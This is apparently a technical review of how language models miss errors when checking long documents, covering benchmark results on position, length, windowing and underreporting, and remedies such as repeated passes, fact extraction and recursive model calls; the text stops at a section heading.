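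LongRCA Bench has 1,140 records of failed runs, and the responsible error typically comes 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single call on the whole record found the exact step in 7.6% of cases, and the best of five existing methods found it in 13.2%. The researchers' method cuts the record into segments, has the model summarise each one and propose suspicious steps, and combines the summaries into an outline of the whole record. The program then retrieves the original text of the proposed steps and earlier instructions that one agent had passed to another, and a final call chooses the step. Unlike a merge step that receives only summaries, this call can check the original wording.

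That raised the score to 24.1%. On a subset of 200 records, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 17.0% with the whole record in one call to 30.0%. Accuracy fell from 28.0% to 22.0% when the researchers replaced the retrieved steps with evenly spaced excerpts, without the summaries and outline, but this difference could be due to chance.

People also disagree about these records. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before the labels were final, but a model that misses the exact step in three out of four records may not be overlooking an obvious mistake every time.

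### What an empty list of errors is worth

Suppose a document contains one error with probability p and otherwise none, and a checker with recall r never gives false alarms. If the checker reports nothing, the chance that the document still contains an error is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

| Recall | Chance of an error before the check: 50% | Chance of an error before the check: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
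| 40% | 38% | 84% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 70% | 23% | 73% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

If a model with 60% recall finds no errors in a document that had a 50% chance of containing one, that chance falls to 29%. Finding none changes little if the document very probably contained an error. It is better evidence against many errors than against one. If a report had six errors and the model had an independent 60% chance of finding each, it would miss all six only 0.4% of the time. Missing all six is more likely when the errors are of a kind the model rarely notices, because the misses are then not independent.

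Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 64.9% of the 245 withdrawn papers, although each contained an error serious enough for its authors to withdraw it. Trouble with the file format may explain some of these misses, because the model found more problems when it received the papers' source text instead of PDFs.

A checker that finds some errors may still miss others. The GPT-5 checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper, of which about 3.9 were real at its precision of 83.2%. If its recall on real mistakes is also 60%, the average paper has about 6.5 of them, and an author who corrects everything on the list still leaves between two and three. When a checker reports no errors, a user can put some trust in that result for arithmetic, where the best systems caught 91% of planted errors. The same result is much weaker evidence that the citations are correct, and almost no evidence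 that a report has left nothing out.

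## Are position, length and windowing to blame for the missed errors?

Position, length and windowing are only partly to blame. In a test with more than 4,000 planted errors, most models did slightly worse in the middle of documents, and cutting the documents into windows hardly changed average recall. Scores were far lower on very long documents, but those were different kinds of documents with different errors. Experiments on program code and translations that changed one thing at a time found larger effects. These experiments suggest that models also miss errors because they report only a few per call, even when the text contains many.

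### 4,123 planted errors in financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built the test FinED-Bench from 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. The documents average about 4,500 words and date from after February 2025, so that the models would not know them from training.

The researchers planted each error by giving GPT-4o a fragment of a document and examples of one type of error, and asking it to write a faulty version. For some errors, they first joined distant paragraphs, such as the first and the last, so that the evidence would be far apart in the finished document. GPT-4o then checked whether each error fitted its surroundings. Finance experts removed any that were not real errors or that readers could not recognise from the document.

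The 15 types of error fall into three groups. General errors (43%) include the date April 31 and a plot of land whose area is missing. Domain errors (30%), such as "debt financing" where the text describes the sale of shares, require some knowledge of finance to detect. Reasoning errors (27%) include totals that don't add up and clauses that contradict each other.

The models received definitions of the error types and had to list the faulty sentences. An answer counted only if it contained the faulty sentence and named the right error type, so a model could notice an error and still be scored as missing it. GPT-4o, for example, flagged a waste plant's capacity given in square metres per day but called it a format error instead of a wrong unit.

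The table shows the results in percent, including those of two second-year finance students who checked a random sample of 100 documents.

| Checker | Recall, general | Recall, domain | Recall, reasoning | Overall precision | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 36.7 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 25.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 49.8 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 50.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 37.8 | 48.3 |
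| Two students | 60.6 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 83–85 | 63.6 |

GPT-4o had the highest recall, but more than 60% of its reports were wrong. Its recall may also be inflated, because it wrote the errors and helped to select them.

These models are now old. On a small English version of the test with 56 documents, GPT-5 had 50.0% recall and 57.3% precision. In a different test, described in Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and GPT-5.5 found 76%.

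### Do models miss more in longer documents?

The best F1 in FinED-Bench was close to 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. The table gives the F1 scores of two models on the six kinds of document for which He and colleagues compared all the models:

| Document | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Industry research reports | 59.7 | 50.3 |
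| Stock research reports | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Tender announcements | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Insurance contracts | 36.9 | 28.1 |
| Regulations | 50.0 | 12.1 |
| Legal documents | 25.0 | 29.2 |

On company bylaws the best score of any model was 16.7%, and on listing prospectuses 14.8%.

He et al. conclude that length severely hurts performance, but other things changed along with length. They planted mainly conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording in contracts and legal documents, and more errors in dates, calculations and units in research reports. Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 69% on wrong units and 2% on ambiguous wording, so a contract could be harder than a research report of the same length. They suspect that GPT-4o did well on regulations because its training data included similar ones, an advantage Qwen3-14B evidently lacked.

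The three lowest scores also seem to come from a separate "hard" set of only 24 documents with 83 errors, since the main set excludes documents above 16,000 words. The hard documents have 32,000 to 120,000 words. Most of the models ran with a context window of 32,768 tokens, so they can't have processed a 50,000-word document in one call.

F1 is also a poor measure for this comparison. The main set has one error per 1,100 words and the hard set one per 20,700, so a model checking the long documents has far more correct text per error in which to raise false alarms. Suppose GPT-4o kept its overall recall of 67% and its main-set rate of about one false alarm per 1,000 words. In an average hard document, it would find 2.3 of the 3.5 errors and raise about 74 false alarms. Its F1 would be about 6%, lower than the best score on bond prospectuses, even though its recall had not changed.

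*Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence because it tested one kind of document and measured recall. It reports that three older GPT models found fewer inconsistencies in software design documents as the documents grew, with a marked drop beyond 5,000 characters.

### Do models miss more in the middle?

He and colleagues divided each document into thirds and scored nine models on the errors in each:

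| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 7.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

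Six of the nine models scored lowest in the middle third, usually by less than 4 points. All six are Qwen models or models that other developers built from them, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose U-shaped curve made the lost-in-the-middle effect famous, did best in the middle here. The end stood out more than the middle, with average scores of 7.1 at the beginning, 6.5 in the middle and 10.4 at the end.

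It's also unclear what the numbers measure, because He and colleagues don't name the metric. It can't be recall on the whole main set, because Qwen3-14B's overall recall was 37.5%, and an overall figure would have to fall between the lowest and highest of the three thirds, 13% and 23%.

Whatever the metric is, position explains little of the shortfall. Assuming each third of the document held the same number of errors, the average score would have risen only from 8 to 11.5 if every model had done as well throughout as in its best third. The researchers didn't test the same error in different positions, so the thirds may have contained different kinds of errors.

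In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) moved the same error to different positions in a file. They took 15 program files with known security flaws, five for each of three kinds of flaw, including one that lets an attacker slip commands into a database through a web form. They put the faulty piece of code, about 500 characters long, at every position in steps of 500 characters, in files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters. Other code from the same file or project filled the rest. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, processed each version five times.

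The models were less likely to find a flaw in a larger file, especially if it appeared late in the file. In the largest files, which were very roughly 7,000 tokens long, they did best at the beginning and did not recover at the end. Sovrano and colleagues call this "lost in the end" and suggest that the models learned to expect flaws near the start, because flaws in real files mostly occur within the first 10,000 characters.

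The prompt is another possible explanation. It named the kind of flaw to look for and asked the model to give one faulty line, if there was any. If the model reports something suspicious early in the file, that false alarm takes the place of the real flaw further down. Suppose that each 500-character block of sound code has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm. A flaw in the first block has no sound blocks before it, but a flaw in the last block of a 25,000-character file has 49, and the chance that none of them triggers a false alarm is 0.98⁴⁹, or 37%. This fits the study's findings that wrong answers in the larger files clustered near the beginning and that position mattered more than file size. The experiment separates the effect of position from that of the error's content, but it can't show whether the model uses late text poorly or reports the first suspicious line.

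Two other studies conflict on both position and length. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o detected errors less often in the middle of long answers than at either end, and less often as the answers got longer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, found that position had no significant effect when six models looked for flaws in single functions, and that detection was better in longer functions. A single function is much shorter than a file, so a position effect may appear only in longer texts. Detection may have been better in longer functions because they contain more of the evidence a model needs.

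### Does cutting the text cause the misses?

He and colleagues tried eight ways of running the check on five models, all from the Qwen family or built from it. The model received the whole document or one window at a time, it looked for all error types at once or for one type per call, and the prompt did or did not contain examples. These are the average results, in percent, under the headings that the paper gives them:

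| Prompt | Whole: precision | Whole: recall | Whole: F1 | Windows: precision | Windows: recall | Windows: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, examples | 36.9 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 38.0 | 20.1 |
| All types, no examples | 32.5 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 11.1 | 39.2 | 16.6 |
| One type, examples | 15.8 | 36.7 | 21.1 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| One type, no examples | 12.1 | 38.3 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 27.6 |

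The best average F1, 30.64%, came from giving the model whole documents, asking for all error types at once and including examples. Asking for all types at once beat asking for one at a time on whole documents but did worse on windows, although the researchers write that it is consistently better.

The paper's two headings for windows are most likely swapped. With whole documents, asking for one type at a time raises recall and cuts precision by more than half, as one would expect from many more calls. The windows show the same pattern, but under the opposite headings. If the headings are swapped back, windows raise recall by 0.8 to 1.2 points and lower precision by 0.9 to 4.7 points in every row. If the headings are right, windows raised recall by about 10 points with one kind of prompt and lowered it by 7 to 10 points with the other, which would be hard to explain.

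The average over all four prompts doesn't depend on the headings. Recall was 33.8% with windows and 32.9% with whole documents, and precision was 21.7% with windows and 24.3% with whole documents. Whole documents therefore did better because the models raised fewer false alarms, not because they found more errors.

He and colleagues attribute the advantage of whole documents to cross-window dependencies, since they planted many errors whose evidence is spread over the document. But cutting the text should then have lowered recall, and it didn't. Perhaps the windows hid some of these errors but helped the models find about as many local ones. Measuring recall for each type of error, with and without windows, would show whether this happened.

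Splitting helped the code checkers much more. Sovrano and colleagues cut 794 real files with flaws into windows of at most 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters and kept the size that gave the highest recall for each model and kind of flaw. Recall rose from about 38% to 51% of the flaws, an average relative increase of 37%. Because they picked the best of four sizes after seeing the results, this increase probably overstates what a user would gain.

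The prompt may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the financial test, a model could return a list of any length, and splitting added about one point of recall. In the code test, it could name only one line per call, so splitting a file into ten windows gave it ten chances to name the right one. The studies also differ in their material and models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

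Precision also fell in the code study, where the researchers traced most of the false alarms to missing context. For example, a line that puts a user's input straight into a database command is dangerous unless the program has already cleaned the input. If the cleaning happens in another window, reporting the line is reasonable. Splitting code into windows can also hide real flaws. In *ChainVul* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws, adding the code on which a flaw depends raised F1 by 7.5% to 13.0% in cases that need such context.

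### Do models report too few errors?

A model can also miss errors because it keeps its list of errors too short for the length of the text. Testing this requires keeping the input the same and changing only how much the model must report. Domhan and Zhu (2025) came close to this in *Same evaluation, more tokens*. They asked GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models to mark the errors in machine translations that professional annotators had already marked. The models received the same translations as short segments (about 100 tokens, including the source text), whole documents (about 500) or five documents joined together (about 2,700).

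The models marked fewer errors in total as the text got longer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked an average document in one call, it wrote about 300 tokens of error reports. When it checked the segments separately, the reports totaled about 1,000 tokens. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of ordinary chatbot answers are shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of errors would be unusually long for such a model.

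They then gave the model the full document but asked it to judge one sentence per call, so the input length and the sentence's position stayed the same as before. The number of marked errors now stayed fairly stable however long the text was, particularly with GPT-4o, and in long texts the marks agreed better with those of the human annotators. Input length can't be the whole cause of the missed errors, because the models found more of them in inputs of the same length. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, uses this method as its main measure of quality.

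The experiment doesn't show why the narrower task helped. The model had less to write, but it also no longer had to search, because the prompt pointed it to one sentence. Two other results suggest that models miss errors partly because of habit. Showing the models five examples of about the right length barely increased the number of errors they marked in long texts. Further training of GPT-4o on 43,307 examples of all three lengths made the number much more consistent, so the model could learn to write longer lists for longer texts. The method also suits translations because most of their errors lie within one sentence. Domhan and Zhu did not test errors that depend on the rest of the document, and the method can't catch a sentence that the translator left out.

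In the financial test, average recall also rose, from 28.5% to 36.7%, when the models were given examples and looked for one type of error per call in the whole document. The document and the positions of the errors were the same, so the models could find those additional errors at that length and in those positions. But they reported roughly 230 sentences for every 100 real errors, up from 77, and only about one in twenty of the additional reports was correct. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring, because a model that looks for one type can't confuse it with another.

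Language models can report too few errors even when the text is only a few sentences long. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models four-sentence passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors (4.9 on average). Without any hint about the number of errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 2.8 too few per passage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 too few. Position, length and windowing cannot explain much of that shortfall in such short passages. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many, so underreporting is not a general trait of language models.

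Yang also varied the number of errors claimed in the prompt. When the claimed number rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the Gemini models' counts hardly changed. When the prompt gave the true number, the models' error counts were much closer to it, but their corrections were only slightly more accurate. A longer list does not guarantee higher recall. For example, GPT-4o had found one real error in a passage with four. When given a count of six, it repeated that error, added five unsupported ones and still missed the other three.

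The same habit appears in tasks other than error detection. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a test on World Bank reports, describes models from every tested family that gave two or three correct items from a longer list, such as the five components of a project, and then ended with a phrase like "among others".

Overloaded models can also list the wrong items. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports a small test in which Gemini 3.0 Pro found 15 of 21 planted errors in a batch of seven supply-chain documents. With 48 documents in batches of eight, detection fell sharply, and the model returned a different set of items in place of the planted ones. The increase from seven documents to eight is too small for length to explain the drop, and the model had found only 3 of 9 errors in a batch of three medical documents, so the kind of document probably mattered as well.

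### Do models lack the knowledge or the reasoning?

Training on finance did not consistently improve scores in FinED-Bench, which suggests that a lack of financial knowledge is not the main cause of the missed errors. DianJin-R1-7B, a financial model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an F1 of 15.8%, against 9.9% for the original model. Fin-R1, built from the same model, scored 3.2%. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, scored 40.0%.

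Thinking mode made a much larger difference. It raised the F1 of Qwen3-8B from 17.4% to 40.0% and that of Qwen3-14B from 27.2% to 43.2%. Most of the gain came from precision, which tripled for the smaller model and doubled for the larger one. Recall rose from 19.1% to 33.7% for the smaller model and from 29.4% to 37.5% for the larger. The input was the same in both modes, so without thinking the models had failed to recognise errors in text they were given.

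He and colleagues raised the F1 of Qwen3-14B from 43.15% to 53.85% by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task) with about 18,000 document fragments, nearly half of which contained a planted error. The model got better at checking full documents after training only on fragments, so the gain probably didn't come from handling long inputs better. The model may have learned more about finance or reasoning, but it may also have learned what these planted errors look like, since the same procedure produced the training and test data. F1 on contradictory dates rose from 46% to 67%, while F1 on conflicting clauses rose only from 26% to 29%.

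Errors weren't hard to find just because they required comparing two passages. GPT-4o found 80% of the contradictory dates and 68% of the conflicting statements, but only 22% of the calculation errors, whose numbers usually stood close together. It found none of the ambiguous sentences. A program could check sums more reliably, but whether a sentence is ambiguous is partly a matter of taste.

The three groups of errors allow a rough estimate of how many misses are due to the need for domain knowledge or reasoning. Qwen3-14B in thinking mode missed 62.5% of all errors. It would have missed 50.2% if it had found domain and reasoning errors as often as general ones, so the extra difficulty of those errors accounts for about 12 percentage points, or a fifth of the misses. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 14 of 35 points, or two-fifths. The estimate assumes that the three groups are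 otherwise equally hard, which He and colleagues didn't test.

The remaining misses are harder to attribute. Qwen3-14B missed half of the general errors, such as impossible dates and missing numbers, although a reader can spot most of them without knowing finance or looking at another page. Position might explain a few percentage points of these misses, while a short list or a wrong type label could explain more. The two students missed 39% of the general errors and 56% of the reasoning errors, so people also miss errors in long documents.

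## What helps a model find what it missed?

Checking a report more than once and collecting its facts in one table are the most promising ways to find missed errors. Researchers developed most of the other remedies for question answering, not for error checking. Each remedy works on only some failures. For example, moving passages around can't supply text outside the window, and an outline of the whole report won't make a model notice a wrong date in text already inside the window.

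### Moving the relevant text

If a model uses the end of its input best, a program can move the relevant passage there, but it has to find that passage first. To do this, attention sorting adds up the model's attention weight on each document as the model begins its answer. It then sorts the documents by weight, with the highest last, and runs the model again.

The usual method repeats this cycle five times. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one sort would be enough if the program first corrected the attention weights for position bias. They estimated the bias at each position from the documents that received little attention, most of which are irrelevant. Each input had about 166 documents and 28,000 tokens, and one document contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of 600 questions that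 each of two models answered correctly.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort, corrected for position bias | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

With the first model, a single sort already moved the right document to 165th place on average, so the correction had nothing left to fix. The second model strongly favours the end of its input, and the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings on the same questions they used to report results, which would tend to overstate how well it works. Both models are old, and an automated research system designed the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

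Sorting doesn't suit a report, whose pages make no sense out of order.

### Repeating the task or the whole text

Repeating text can improve accuracy without changing the order of the pages. In the maths test, a copy of the target problem at the end of the input restored most of the lost accuracy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeated the entire prompt, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on one list task from 21% to 97%. Padding the input with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated text.

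A second copy of the report likely helps because of causal masking. When the model processes page 5 of the second copy, it can attend to the whole report, which could help it notice contradictions. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, a second copy of the 40,000-token report raises the input cost from 32 to 64 cents.

Gains on broader tests are much smaller. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating the full prompt raised the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 1.6 points. On the long-context benchmark RULER, it added 1.5 and 2.3 points at two input lengths and nothing at a third. On general knowledge questions, two of three models did slightly worse. Repeating only the instructions at the end of a report adds very little text, so it's worth doing even if the gain is small.

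### Longer reasoning

Thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's recall on financial documents from 19% to 34%, but long reasoning can also fail. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much DeepSeek-V3.2 copied from the input when reasoning about maths problems with 64,000 tokens of text. When less than 40% of the reasoning overlapped with the input, the model solved 55% to 64% of the problems. At higher overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens.

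The pattern also held among problems that needed the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Copying may still be a symptom of failing to find the relevant facts, since a model that can't find them has more reason to go through the text again. A checker's instructions can at least limit its quotations to suspicious sentences.

### Repairing the model

In *What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?*, Gupte, Dixit and colleagues (2025) tested three fixes on GM-Extract, a task from General Motors. The input was about 4,000 tokens long and described 22 or 25 control variables used in vehicles, either as structured lists or as paragraphs. The model had to answer a question about one variable and give the number of the document that described it. The researchers placed that document at different positions in the input and ran each set-up 50 times.

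The first repair, position rescaling, shrinks the distances some attention heads use, so their attention falls off more slowly. The second, hidden-state scaling, changes one number that tracks position in the model's internal representation. The third, fine-tuning, used 120,000 examples, half of them with the target in the middle. The table shows the average percentage correct across positions.

| Model | Answer, lists | Answer, paragraphs | Document number, lists | Document number, paragraphs |
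|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 53 | 72 | 35 | 63 |
| with position rescaling | 60 | 77 | 46 | 61 |
| with hidden-state scaling | 65 | 71 | 47 | 59 |
| with fine-tuning | 59 | 87 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 79 | 24 | 28 |
| with position rescaling | 55 | 74 | 21 | 31 |
| with hidden-state scaling | 54 | 71 | 14 | 23 |
| with fine-tuning | 47 | 54 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no repair | 98 | 76 | 96 | 99 |

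The repairs raised 9 of Vicuna's 12 scores and lowered 11 of Llama-2's 12. Vicuna has had instruction tuning and this Llama-2 model has not, which may explain the difference. Without any repairs, the newer Llama 3.1 8B beat both models on three of the four measures, but its accuracy in naming the right document fell to 84% and 89% when the input grew to 12,000 tokens.

Vicuna often gave the right answer but the wrong document number. A model checking a report may likewise give the wrong page number for an error, so it should quote each faulty sentence word for word. A program can then find the quotation in the report.

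These repairs need access to the model's internals, as does the attention correction in *Found in the Middle*. Fine-tuning improved error detection in the financial test, but it took thousands of examples with planted errors.

### Giving each window some of the rest

When the evidence lies outside the window, the program can attach a piece of it. The cheapest addition is the section path, such as "Results > Side effects", which requires no model call. Attaching a 1,000-token outline to each of the twelve windows of the 40,000-token report adds about 10 cents, plus 32 cents for the call that writes the outline. Sending the whole report with every window would take 480,000 tokens and cost $3.84, unless the provider charges less for repeated input.

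Search systems use a related method called contextual retrieval. A model receives the whole document and one piece of it, and writes a short note explaining where the piece belongs. The system stores the note with the piece so that a search can find the piece more easily.

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested the notes on Danish and Polish laws in *CRAwLeR*. One Polish passage says that "the specific purpose grant referred to in paragraph 1" arrives between 6 May and 15 October, but only paragraph 1 says that the grant pays for school textbooks. The test included only questions for which an ordinary search failed to put the right passage in the top ten results. With the notes, the best search put it there for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the questions were chosen for the ordinary search's failures, and any change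 to the search would probably have fixed a few of them.

They also suspected that the model was losing the piece in the middle of the long law. They cut one law into parts of 32,000 tokens, with an overlap of 8,000, and had the model write a local note from each part. With these notes, the right passage reached the top ten for 17 of 29 questions, against 18 with notes written from the whole law. The local notes did worse in the top five (12 against 16) and better in the top 100 (28 against 26), so neither kind of note was clearly better.

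Many of the notes were bad. In the four Polish cases that the researchers examined because every search had failed, the notes mostly just paraphrased the passage. In three of eight Danish failures, the note described the wrong topic. Using a weaker model to write the notes lowered the Polish top-ten rate from 59% to 42%, while changing the search model made almost no difference. A wrong note could do more harm in error checking, because the model might judge a correct sentence against it.

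The gain also shrinks when the search system is stronger. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) used one model call per piece of text to write a title, a summary, keywords and sample questions. On 951 questions about scientific papers, this raised recall of the relevant passages by 5.5 points over the section path, which needs no model call. With two stronger search systems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Contextual retrieval did about as well as Mangla's method but used roughly six to nine times as many input tokens.

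Both studies measured whether a search finds a passage, not whether a model finds an error in it. For error detection, the safest additions are probably definitions and abbreviations copied word for word, since copying avoids the risk of misdescribing them.

Bridging windows are another way to restore context. Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, cut 510 contracts into short windows and added a bridging window for each neighbouring pair, made of the second half of one and the first half of the next. This is equivalent to overlapping the windows by half. The bridges raised Qwen-2 7B's score from 36.1% to 51.9% with a detailed prompt, but lowered it from 32.4% to 26.8% with a basic one. Each bridge is another window that can produce a wrong answer, and with the basic prompt the model produced wrong answers too easily. The scores come from automatic text comparison, which Klem and Al found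 unreliable for short answers.

### Extract first, compare afterwards

A two-pass design can help a model find contradictions between distant parts of a document. In the first pass, the model lists every figure, date, definition and promise in each window without judging any of them. In the second, a program groups the entries that describe the same thing, and the model compares them. For example, the program would put "patients enrolled: 312" from window 1 next to "patients enrolled: 321" from window 9.

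Grouping also reduces the number of comparisons. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes a test in which a model must find all contradicting pairs of claims in a collection. The work of checking every pair grows with the square of the number of claims. A report with 600 extracted facts has 179,700 pairs, but if the facts fall into 200 groups of three, only 600 pairs remain.

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with 700 memos containing 2,500 statements, in which exactly 15 memos contradict the others. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another schedules Ms. Lee for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the course's teacher for Friday at 2 p.m. The contradiction appears only when a reader combines the first two facts, so grouping by topic would not be enough. The paper notes that reading the memos once and building a reusable table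 of relationships is more efficient than searching separately for evidence on each suspicious claim.

GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of cases when it read everything in one call, at $1.17 per case. With mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets the model run commands on files, it succeeded in every case at $0.58 per case. With OpenCode, another coding agent with file access, it succeeded in 10%. Tools therefore help only if the model uses them well. The test is easier than proofreading in one respect, because the model is told how many conflicts to find.

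The first pass is the weak point, because the model has to extract both sides of a contradiction for it to be found later. The instructions need to ask for facts that look unimportant, such as the temperature of a storeroom. They also need to ask for a separate list of the results the report promises, so that a later call can search the whole report for any that never appear.

### Notes, searches and recursive calls

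In *Chain of Agents* (2024), a separate model call reads each window in order, updates the notes from the previous call and passes them on. After the last window, a "manager" call answers from the final notes. If the first call notes the figure 312 and later calls keep it, the call that reads window 9 can compare it with the 321 there.

The figure has to be kept in eight successive sets of notes to get that far. If each call keeps it with a probability of 95%, it arrives 66% of the time, and at 90%, only 43%. A program can avoid this loss by adding notes to a permanent list instead of letting each call rewrite them, but the list grows. Notes also pass only forward. Nothing in window 2 marks the storeroom temperature as worth recording, because the rule it breaks comes six windows later.

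An agent can reread its input. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that takes one claim, searches other articles for evidence against it and scores how inconsistent the claim is. Checking a report this way would require a separate search for each of several hundred claims.

Recursive Language Models (RLMs; Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) let a model decide how to process a long text, which is stored as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model receives only basic information, such as the length of the text and a short sample. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a model on any slice or combination of slices. The code can make hundreds of these calls in a short loop, including one for every pair of windows.

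With GPT-5, this raised accuracy on *Oolong*'s counting questions at 131,000 tokens from 44% to 56%. On a variant that requires comparing pairs of entries, F1 rose from 0.1% to 58%, and to 76% when the calls could make further calls. The pair task's average cost rose from $0.16 to between $0.33 and $0.39, and a few runs cost far more than the rest. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, accuracy on the counting questions rose from 36% to 48% but fell to 26% and 32% with deeper recursion, partly because the model often wrote faulty code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of these experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found redundant calls, badly formatted answers and very long running times.

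In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model specifically to work this way. They tested it on five tasks from the benchmark behind *No More Free Lunch*, including finding contradictions in a million tokens and detecting what is missing from 32,000 tokens. The average score was 7.9 for Qwen3.8-27B reading the text directly, 19.1 for the same model as an RLM and 39.8 after training, which is still low. The trained version also used about half as many tokens. The researchers modelled the synthetic training tasks on the types of task in the test, so the gain may be smaller on others.

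RLMs can also be expensive. On the memo task, GPT-5.6 Sol as an RLM succeeded in 92% of cases at $7.23 per case, about twelve times the cost of mini-swe-agent. A 40,000-token report fits into one call, so a fixed two-pass program is probably enough.

### Checking the same text again

If one pass finds each error with probability r, and misses are independent, k passes find a share of

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

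Running a model over the same text again finds some of the errors it missed, but usually fewer than if the misses in each pass were independent. With independent misses, two passes at 50% recall would find 75% of the errors on average, and three would find 87.5%. Suppose instead that half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each pass finds each easy error 90% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time. One pass still finds 50% on average, but two find only 59% and three find 64%.

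Published results range from almost full independence to no gain at all:

| Test | One pass | Combined passes | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up statements in cardiology answers, 3 runs | 36–41% | 71–80% | 73–80% |
| Errors in software texts, 2 runs | about 33% | 43% | about 54% |
| Errors in scientific papers (o3 on SPOT), 4 runs | 18% | 38% | 56% |

The cardiology figures come from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). They are probably too high, because people audited only the answers that at least one run had flagged, so the count left out errors that every run missed. In Litvak's psychology papers, by contrast, running the same model three times revealed no additional errors.

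The software figures come from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the material, together found 42.7% of the errors. The single-pass figure in the table is estimated from the overlap between two such reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews.

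A second pass should start in a fresh session. In a study by Song, a second pass in the same session produced 62% more false positives and didn't improve recall.

Two passes also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose pass A finds 12 real errors, pass B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Pass B found half of A's errors, so its recall is about 50%. Its 10 errors are therefore about half the total, which means the report has about 20. The two passes found 16 of them and missed about four. If both passes tend to miss the same errors, the number missed is higher.

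Repeated passes also accumulate false reports. If a text has 20 errors and each pass reports 10 real errors and 10 false ones, two independent passes find 15 real errors but may produce 20 false reports, which lowers precision from 50% to 43%. Keeping only what both passes report would remove most of the false reports but cut recall to 25%.

A separate filtering call is usually a better compromise. The method in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) sends the flagged sentences to a second call, which keeps only the inconsistent ones. This call should also receive the text around each sentence and the evidence against it.

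### A procedure for the 40,000-token report

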